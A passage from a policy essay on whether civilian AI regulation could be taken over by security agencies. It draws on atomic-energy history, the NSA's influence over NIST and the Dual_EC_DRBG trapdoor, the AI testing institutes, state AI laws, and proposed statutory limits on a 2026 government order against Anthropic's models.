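
### NASA and the secret satellites

The United States handled space differently. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the armed forces wanted to run the American space programme, but President Eisenhower preferred a civilian agency. Congress created NASA in July 1958 and left military space projects to the Defense Department. It told NASA to share information about its work as widely as was practicable and appropriate, which was nearly the reverse of the rule for atomic energy.

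By then Eisenhower had approved Corona, a secret CIA and Air Force programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Its managers told the public that the satellites were for scientific research. Corona brought back its first pictures in August 1960. NASA launched astronauts on live television, but the government didn't acknowledge the office that came to run its spy satellites until 1992.

The split between NASA and the agencies that handled secret space work allowed much more openness than the Atomic Energy Commission did, because NASA didn't have to keep most of the secrets itself. It was not entirely separate from secret work, though. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA issued a CIA cover story that one of its weather research aircraft was missing.

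For AI, the NASA arrangement would mean a civilian body for commercial models and a separate secret programme for military ones. This would protect most researchers and customers from secrecy. But NASA did not prevent or supervise Corona, and a civilian AI regulator in the same position would not know what the secret programme was building. The arrangement would therefore do little for people who mainly fear a secret government AGI project.

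### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference is that atomic energy began as a government programme, while frontier AI began in private companies with shareholders and customers around the world. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs, the factories, the patents and nearly all the knowledge, and Congress told the president to transfer them from the Army to the commission. Power Magazine describes the difficulty as how to put civilians in control of an entirely military programme. The government has no AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project to transfer, unless one exists in secret.

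The nuclear case can't show whether early civilian regulation prevents a security takeover, because the takeover came first. It's better evidence about how much control civilians can recover afterwards. They recovered a fair amount within a year of the war's end, which should slightly reassure people who think a security takeover of AI would be permanent. But the secrecy of the wartime project continued after the transfer to civilian control, and it's hard to know how much of that was due to the Act and how much to the Cold War.

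Secrecy by default would be much harder to impose on AI because AI development started in the open. In 1946 few people outside the government needed plutonium or knew how to make it. A law that made "all data" about building frontier models secret would cover thousands of published papers and the daily work of companies with hundreds of millions of users. Those companies could afford to fight the law in court. Secrecy would be more likely to spread gradually, through contracts and security clearances.

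Foreign partners might still suffer much as they did in 1946. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the bomb, but the Act cut them off from American nuclear information. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a resulting "substantial rift" with Britain, which went on to build its own bomb. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shut out allies in the same way, though only for 18 days.

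AI is harder to control physically. A bomb needs material that only enormous plants could produce, so the state could own all of it, whereas a trained model is a file and the closest equivalent to uranium is chips. On the other hand, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council didn't exist when Truman signed the Act. A new civilian AI agency would have large, experienced security agencies around it from the start, and they might begin to influence it sooner than they did the Atomic Energy Commission.

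Writers cite the nuclear case on both sides of the debate over government control of AI. Advocates of an AI "Manhattan Project" treat it as proof that the government can build something extraordinary very fast, but they say less about what happened after 1945. An opinion piece summarized by OODA Loop uses those later years to warn against nationalizing AI. It responds to an expert who had proposed copying the Atomic Energy Commission, with the government owning the AI infrastructure and private companies operating it. The piece objects that the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, and claims that peaceful nuclear power could otherwise have cut costs to consumers "to near zero over time".

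The first half of this is fair, since the commission spent its early years mainly on bombs and the monopoly kept private companies out of nuclear power until 1954. The claim about costs is much less believable. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the power station, and the private American companies that owned reactors from the late 1950s onwards never produced power that was close to free. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute draws its history from airlines and communications and doesn't use the atomic commission, although the commission was a much purer case of state ownership than either.

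The proposal to copy the Atomic Energy Commission would risk repeating its conflict of interest, which neither side's economic arguments address. At Hanford, the government owned the plant, a private company ran it, and the agency responsible for public safety was also the customer for the plutonium. An AI version would need a separate safety regulator from the start, with authority over the government's own data centres. Congress did not create such a regulator for nuclear weapons in its 1946, 1954 or 1974 legislation.

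## Can security agencies turn civilian oversight into their own tool?

Critics of AI regulation worry that a civilian regulator will compile lists, hire experts and get companies used to obeying it, and that a defence or intelligence agency will take over what it has built some years later. If the critics are right, early regulation could raise both the chance of a security takeover and the harm it does. The Atomic Energy Commission is not an example of such a takeover, because it made weapons from its first day.

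### What each instrument would hand over

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the Commerce Department their training plans and red-team results, and to report who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. This information would be very useful to an official planning to take over frontier AI development.

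Commerce relied on the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act. In its draft rule of September 2024, which would have made the reports quarterly, it explained that the government needed to know whether the defence industry could rely on these models. So the reporting duty had a security purpose from the start, although a civilian department ran it. The Act keeps company information confidential, but the president can disclose it if he decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A later president could therefore have given the reports to the Pentagon without a new law.

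Trump instead revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, and the duty ended. There is no public sign that a security agency misused the reports. Because Congress had never voted on the duty, the president could end it by executive order, and a president could restore it the same way for as long as the DPA's information power lasts.

A full register of computing power would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would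 find the chips by combining mandatory reports with their own spying, records of power use and tips from whistleblowers.

Security agencies would help to build this register, so nobody would need to redirect it. A president who wanted to claim most of the country's computing power for a state project could use the register to locate it. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier.

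Customer-identity checks collect information that officials would struggle to get anywhere else. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The FBI can already demand customers' names and addresses from communications companies without asking a judge, but only if someone has recorded them.

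*The Off Switch* (2026), by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, points out that the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have done much less damage if the company had recorded its users' nationality. But with those records, officials would also have found the order easier to justify, and they might use such a power more often.

Testers need access to the model itself, often without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. An intelligence agency could send its own staff to the tests and use the model without those safeguards to look for software flaws it could exploit. If access depends on a voluntary agreement, the government and the company can change the terms by signing a new one. The president could also temporarily assign experienced civilian testers to a defence agency.

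Licensing is the most powerful instrument because a developer that refuses the conditions can't sell its product. A licensing agency could require researchers to hold security clearances, or developers to give the Defense Department a copy of every model. If the statute left such conditions to the agency, a new agency head could add them without going back to Congress.

### How the NSA regained civilian computer security

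The best-documented case of a security agency gaining influence over a civilian one involves the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI's parent agency, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department that was called the National Bureau of Standards in the early 1980s.

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a White House directive known as NSDD-145. It gave the NSA's director authority to "review and approve all standards" for the security of computers and communications, including systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards could issue only the computer-security standards that a steering group had approved. The president's national security adviser chaired the group, which included the Defense Secretary and the head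 of the CIA but not the Commerce Secretary.

An NSA official, Clinton Brooks, later wrote in a memo that his agency had "engineered" the directive, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* by EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned against the NSA's role. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (June 1985), however, called the directive a positive step towards protecting sensitive information.

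EPIC adds that John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, then extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. This probably refers to the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its full title mentions only federal systems, so EPIC may be overstating the policy's reach.

In the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988, Congress gave the National Bureau of Standards back the job of writing standards for sensitive unclassified information in federal computers. The NSA would give technical advice, and the bureau would follow NSA guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. The president could veto a standard, but he had to do so himself, notify two congressional committees and publish the decision. The law did not cover military and intelligence systems.

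The bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year. In March 1989, less than fifteen months after the Act, the heads of NIST and the NSA signed an agreement on how to carry it out. Bruce Schneier reprinted the agreement in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996). NIST promised to ask for the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters. A working group of three people from each agency would review all the security techniques NIST was developing before they were made public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could appeal to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the dispute might go on to the president. NIST could not act on the disputed matter until it was settled.

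NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said the agency's agreement with the NSA "provides a structure for discussions" when civilian and security concerns conflict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Six weeks later, GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) warned that the NSA might be getting more than the advisory role Congress intended.

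The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reached a harsher conclusion in its 1994 report *Information Security and Privacy*. The Act let only the president block a standard, and only in public, but the agreement let NSA staff delay a proposed standard, or have it changed or dropped, during private talks. Officials from both agencies replied that the NSA only gave advice, and that no president had ever used the public veto, which they took as a sign that the relationship worked well. The Office answered that an arrangement could satisfy both agencies without being what Congress had wanted.

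Brooks gave the advisers a better defence of the NSA's position. He said that if the agency waited for NIST to announce a standard before objecting, the technology would already be public. That is true of cryptography and would often be true of AI, so a security agency will nearly always ask for a say early and in private.

The NSA recovered much of its influence through an agreement signed by two officials, without an emergency, a new law or a court case. The Act still made some difference. Under Reagan's directive, the NSA's director had openly approved every standard. After the Act, GAO and the technology advisers could judge the agencies' actions against a statute, but neither could make NIST end the agreement.

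### The random-number standard

The possible effects of this influence became clear much later. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which had come from the NSA. Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can read whatever its keys protect.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step the program holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points secretly made P = dQ, for some number d that only they know. From one output they can work out sQ, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. They then multiply by d:

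d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the next secret number and all later output. Nobody else can calculate d from P and Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody knows it. Cryptographers call such a hidden advantage a trapdoor.

Researchers pointed out in 2005 that the generator could contain a trapdoor. In 2006 others showed that its output wasn't quite random, and that alone should have disqualified it. NIST kept it at the NSA's urging. Dropping more digits from the output would have fixed the randomness problem and, as people realized later, removed the trapdoor as well. NIST let users generate their own points P and Q, but a product had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's certification. NIST later explained that the Defense Department was already using the generator and that the agency had thought a trapdoor unlikely.

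In September 2013, newspapers published documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden describing an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support in April 2014, as FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported.

NIST's outside advisory board then recruited seven experts to examine how NIST made its standards, and published their opinions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". A NIST employee told the experts that the institute had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to adopt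 a generator that could have one.

Another of the seven, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, thought NIST was probably too hard on itself, but wanted it to have enough mathematicians to judge an algorithm without depending on the NSA. The board agreed that NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST's acting director accepted that the agency needed more expertise of its own (NIST, 2014).

The government has never publicly confirmed that the NSA had the trapdoor, and the damage may have been limited. FCW noted that the generator wasn't in wide use because experts had long suspected it. But more than 50 certified products included it, and some versions of a popular security library used it by default. The NSA has also given NIST good advice. It strengthened an important encryption standard in the 1970s, although it argued for shortening that standard's keys, which made them easier to crack.

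NIST's openness as a civilian agency helped a good deal. Outsiders found the flaws because they could read the drafts, and the seven experts could question NIST's staff and publish their views. But nobody from the NSA attended the experts' main meeting, and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it. NIST knew about the possible trapdoor for eight years and did too little about it because it lacked the expertise and confidence to contradict the NSA.

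### The AI testing institutes

CAISI has close ties to security agencies and has worked with them almost from the beginning, but these ties are not evidence that the agencies have redirected it. In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), NIST and the department agreed to collaborate on AI safety and security. The agreement also covered the agency that maintains nuclear warheads. In November 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, whose members included the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, as well as civilian bodies such as the National Institutes of Health.

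The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. NIST says developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

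The renegotiation shows how easily an administration can steer an institute that has no statute, and it can do the same through appointments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the administration pushed out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. An official with statutory protection, like the atomic energy commissioners of 1946, would have been harder to remove.

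The executive order of June 2026 came closer to a real transfer, because it let the NSA's director decide which models the new voluntary testing scheme covered. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CAISI, by contrast, had published the names of its partners. If more testing moves to the NSA, the public will learn less about it, even if the companies and the tests stay the same.

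The British institute had ties to security agencies even earlier, as the head of GCHQ advised the taskforce it grew out of. Its voluntary testing agreements include one that Microsoft announced in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

British law makes it particularly easy for such a body to share what it learns. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give information to the intelligence services to help their work without breaching a duty of confidence. An official at the UK AISI could therefore lawfully pass on a company's test results in most cases, whatever the company had expected. There is no public evidence that an official has used this law to misuse AI test results. But because cooperation with intelligence agencies was part of the institute's job from the start, outsiders would struggle to tell when sharing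 had become redirection.

### What the agencies can do without these tools

Supporters of regulation can reply that a government doesn't need any of this to take control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no register, customer list or licensing law for frontier models, and it still forced two of them off the market. The targets aren't much of a secret either, because anybody who reads the news can name the five or six leading American developers. A government could also locate a very large data centre fairly easily without a mandatory report, using the methods Scher and colleagues describe for finding chips.

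This reply is convincing for the largest companies but much weaker for small clusters and individual customers, which officials can't identify from news reports. If AI progress makes small clusters dangerous, as Barnett expects, a register would become more useful to a regulator and, for the same reason, to a security agency.

Another reply is that a civilian body can contradict the security agencies. CAISI's staff helped end the June order, and few others outside the labs could have given an opinion that officials had to take seriously.

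NIST had public procedures and a statute on its side when it considered Dual_EC_DRBG, but it still gave way to the NSA because the NSA knew more mathematics. CAISI would be in the same position if the NSA gave it a classified finding that a model was dangerous and wouldn't let its staff repeat the test. CAISI would have to trust the finding or reject it without proof. A civilian institute can disagree usefully only if it has enough of its own experts, access to the same models, and a director whom the White House can't dismiss for saying something unwelcome.

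### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | How officials could redirect it | Help to a takeover | Help to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from large developers | The president orders the regulator to share them | Small, since officials can ask a few known companies directly | Large if the public or Congress sees them |
| Compute register | The agencies get access, then claim the machines under the DPA | Small for huge data centres, large for small clusters | Moderate, more if it lists the government's own clusters |
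| Customer-identity checks | Investigators demand the records | Large, because no other list exists | Small |
| Model access for testers | A new agreement admits other agencies | Moderate, especially without safeguards | Large if the testers are independent and can publish |
| Licensing | A new agency head adds conditions | Large, because a company can't refuse | Large if the criteria are public and courts hear appeals |

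These ratings are rough judgements, but they suggest that critics and supporters of regulation often have different kinds of rules in mind. Published safety reports give the public a good deal of information, but they give a security agency almost nothing it couldn't get by asking. Customer records help the state monitor people but are of little use to anyone trying to oversee the state.

A compute register would do most for accountability if the government had to list its own computers too. A secret project in a private data centre might then be noticed because the company could not account for all the computers it owned. Intelligence agencies would probably demand an exemption, which would let them see everyone else's computers while keeping their own hidden.

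Licensing is the hardest form of oversight to judge, because the government could use the power to stop a reckless company to make a careful one work for the Pentagon. A narrow statute, under which the agency could refuse a licence only for failing a published test, would let a later president block models but not take them. He might still abuse that power, for instance by having the agency find fault with a company he disliked. But to make the company build something for the armed forces, he would need a different law, such as the Defense Production Act, which he could use whether or not the licensing agency existed.

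## Can civilian law limit the state as well as companies?

Even under a narrow licensing law, the president would still have the Defense Production Act, the export statute and the Pentagon's purchasing powers. A developer that published every test result the law required could still receive a secret order. This is a gap in the lesser-evil argument, because its supporters fear government action but mostly ask for laws that regulate companies.

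### What the existing laws leave out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. A company that sells the same system to the public and to a defence ministry has to follow the Act. A separate system built only for the ministry is exempt, although the Act would apply if the police later used it against ordinary crime. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act would therefore do little to limit a European government that took over a lab and used its systems only for defence.

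California's SB 53 has similar but less obvious exemptions. It makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect national security. New York's RAISE Act requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as common safeguards that other states should adopt.

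California could not regulate a frontier model that a federal agency trained in its own laboratory, because the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. The state's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which a government laboratory doesn't have. If the agency instead hired a private lab under a classified contract, the lab would still have to report on its commercial models, but it could leave out the secret one wherever the contract forbids disclosure. An employee who tried to warn California about the secret model might commit a crime by describing it to a state official who lacks a clearance.

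The state laws would therefore do little to restrain a federal project. But they give information about frontier labs to officials who don't work for the president and who might notice if a lab suddenly changed what it was doing. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove that outside scrutiny.

### Congress and the states after the elections

By the end of November 2026 Congress had not preempted the states' frontier AI laws, but President Trump had tried to weaken state AI laws without it. His executive order of December 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Commerce's review had stalled by May. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft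 statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Informal pressure worked better. A frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, so Utah had nothing to appeal.

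The main bill in Congress began in June as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would also have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in statute and given it $300 million over three years. This would have made it harder for an administration to change CAISI's purpose by renaming it and renegotiating its agreements. But the auditing rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, whereas the export statute has no expiry date.

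The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but as of 29 November she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast (2026), in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Her version would do more to keep independent state officials informed.

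Neither version seems to limit the federal government's other powers over AI. The bill may also not give civilian officials enough power until it is too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". By then, a president would probably also be considering emergency powers.

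The Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They have good reason to limit this president, but he can veto their bills. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Alternatively, they could put the limits in a bill he badly wants. Lawmakers of both parties were trying this in November with chip-export rules, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

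### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June in response to a government order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Anthropic, the order met none of these standards. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic was losing sales of its best product at the time, but it had published a plan for such a process two days earlier.

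In this plan, its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that an agency could act against a developer on four grounds:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The outside evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

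The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, and an emergency restriction might lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and might have no power to act on its own opinion of a risk.

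These limits are real, but they apply only to the agency that Anthropic wants Congress to empower. The framework does not stop Commerce from sending another export letter or the president from declaring an emergency.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release. This is an important weakness compared with Anthropic's blueprint, published eight days later. If the company ignored a finding that a model was dangerous, officials who wanted to stop the release might again turn to export law. By September Lehane was asking for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the labs now largely govern themselves, but he proposed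 no limits on the government's powers.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the rules they propose. Axios predicted that Anthropic's plan would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports the same complaint from critics close to the White House and notes that OpenAI earlier lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorses.

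The companies' interests also affect which limits on government they are likely to lobby for. Every developer gains from a right of appeal and rules against favouritism. A company that hopes for defence contracts gains much less from a rule that exposes secret projects to inspection, so others will probably have to lobby for that rule.

### Eight ways to limit the government

A law meant to limit the state would need most of these features.

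| Feature | Failure it addresses | How an emergency could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | A company learns the standard only when an order arrives | The new danger doesn't fit the definition |
| Written reasons | Officials never have to explain what they fear | They classify the explanation |
| Time limits | An order outlasts the danger | The president keeps renewing it |
| Judicial review | Officials exceed their legal powers | Judges defer, or rule too late |
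| Reports to Congress | Legislators learn of an order from the news | The president delays, or briefs only a few leaders |
| An inspector general | Nobody inside government investigates misuse | The president dismisses the inspector |
| A wall between testers and intelligence users | Spies use test access to find flaws they can exploit | Frightened legislators remove the wall |
| An exclusive-procedure clause | Officials avoid the new law by using an old one | The president claims power under the Constitution |

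Thresholds are hard to set because AI changes so fast. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against basing them on the computing power used in training. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below that bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing.

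Anthropic's framework uses both methods. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A federal AGI project could easily spend that much. Both proposals are about companies, but Congress could bring such a project under the same rules by defining "developer" to include government agencies.

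Time limits often fail because renewal is easy. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, because every president since has renewed it each year. A safer AI order would end after a fixed period unless a court or Congress approved an extension.

Presidents have also ignored their duty to inform Congress. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to notify the intelligence committees. A Lebanese magazine revealed the sales that November. Lau and colleagues report that the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to respond quickly to AI incidents by calling on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. But those contacts can keep quiet, so Congress also needs a right to receive the order itself within a short deadline.

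An inspector general can read classified files that outsiders can't, but has little protection from being fired by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back.

A wall would stop intelligence officers from using a safety tester's access for their own operations. Anthropic's framework would let information move fairly freely within government, since agencies and national laboratories would receive companies' incident reports, which would be exempt from public-records laws. There are good reasons to share warnings about cyberattacks, so the wall would have to restrict access to the model without blocking warnings about it. Congress removed much of an older wall between intelligence officers and criminal investigators in the USA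 PATRIOT Act, after the attacks of September 2001.

The exclusive-procedure clause matters most, because officials who can choose another law can avoid all the other limits. Under the clause, the government could restrict a frontier model on safety grounds only through the new statute. Congress tried this with wiretaps in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. Amodei lists the 1978 Act among the protections that keep the American state in check. After September 2001, President George W. Bush nevertheless authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants the Act required, and the public did not find out for four years. His lawyers argued that Congress had overridden the 1978 clause by authorizing war against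 al-Qaeda, and that the Constitution gave him the power anyway.

In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within eight weeks, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents this power and had decided not to.

The steel companies knew about the seizure, objected to it and sued. The wiretapping was secret, and telephone companies cooperated with it. A government AGI project might well resemble the wiretapping, since the 2025 forecasting workshop thought a willing contractor more likely than a coerced one. A willing contractor won't sue, so the reports to Congress, the inspector general and whistleblower protections would matter more than judicial review.

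### What the courts might protect

The Constitution sets some limits on the state, whatever Congress does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how American courts would treat a requirement that companies get government approval before releasing a model, and a rule that makes some AI research secret.

They expect approval rules to survive if Congress clearly authorizes them. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did cover releasing a model, they think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme with fair procedures. Secrecy rules would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

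In the 1990s, the US government treated Snuffle, an encryption program written by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, as a munition that needed an export licence. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work. A federal court held that the program's source code was speech. The appeals court was much more doubtful about object code, the form that computers run, and the case left no binding precedent.

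So the courts would probably protect a researcher's paper better than a company's model. This makes it less likely that AI research will become secret by default, as nuclear data did in 1946, but it gives a company little help when the government wants to restrict its model's weights.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that an AI regulator would need a new statute. Companies could also use the doctrine to argue against a broad reading of the export law, though judges may apply it less strictly when officials cite national security. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, and note that emergency law may already let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

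If judges treated releasing a model as speech, the Constitution itself might require some of the features in the table. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board must act quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove its case there.

### The June jailbreak under a statute that binds the government

Suppose Congress had passed Anthropic's framework in 2025 with all eight features added. The deadlines in this example are invented, but the jailbreak is the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

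1. **Thursday 11 June.** Amazon sends its report to the agency. The agency gives Anthropic a copy and tells two congressional committees that it has opened a case.
2. **Friday to Sunday.** Testers try the same prompts on Fable and on weaker models. They score the results on a published scale, perhaps like the one that Anthropic later began drafting with other companies. The scale would separate a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, from a minor one, which only gets the model to do something its safeguards block as a precaution.
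3. **Monday 15 June.** The agency publishes its finding. Any classified evidence goes to the committees and to a judge with access to secret material. If the testers agree with Anthropic that the jailbreak is minor, the company gets three weeks to fix it and Fable stays on sale.
4. **The same day, if the testers find a serious danger.** The agency suspends Fable for seven days and sues to keep it off the market. Mythos stays available to the organizations using it to repair their software.
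5. **By Monday 22 June.** A judge upholds the suspension or it ends. The inspector general later examines how officials handled the case.

Step 4 shows a weakness in Anthropic's plan. If Congress chose the strictest of the company's proposed safeguards, the agency could not act on its own opinion of a risk. It would have to wait until Anthropic or its outside evaluator found Fable dangerous, because a jailbreak reported by another company isn't one of the four grounds. The agency would be powerless in the kind of emergency that alarmed the White House, and officials would have a better excuse for using export law. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency act on its own tests for a few days while it waits for a judge.

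The president could bypass the agency on the first evening, before it had found anything, or on Monday if he disliked its finding. Without the exclusive-procedure clause, Commerce could send the same letter it sent in June. A clause that merely kept the agency's work separate from export control wouldn't prevent this, because the June order was formally about foreigners but removed the models for everyone. The clause would have to forbid any order under another law that has the effect of withdrawing a model from Americans. Commerce could still stop a named foreign army from using Fable or restrict exports of its weights.

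The president might then turn to the 1977 law on economic emergencies, which requires an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials' suspicion that one Mythos customer had ties to China might be enough, so the clause would have to cover that law too. He could also skip the statutes and claim that the Constitution lets him act alone to defend the country. Anthropic would have a strong case, but a president who wanted a model offline for two weeks might achieve that before a court ruled against him. Truman kept control of the steel mills for most of eight weeks before he lost in court, and the June order lasted only 18 days.

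Anthropic would still be better off than it was in June, when it switched both models off within five hours of receiving the letter. It could ask a judge that evening to suspend the order, and the government's lawyers would have to explain why a law forbidding such orders didn't apply.
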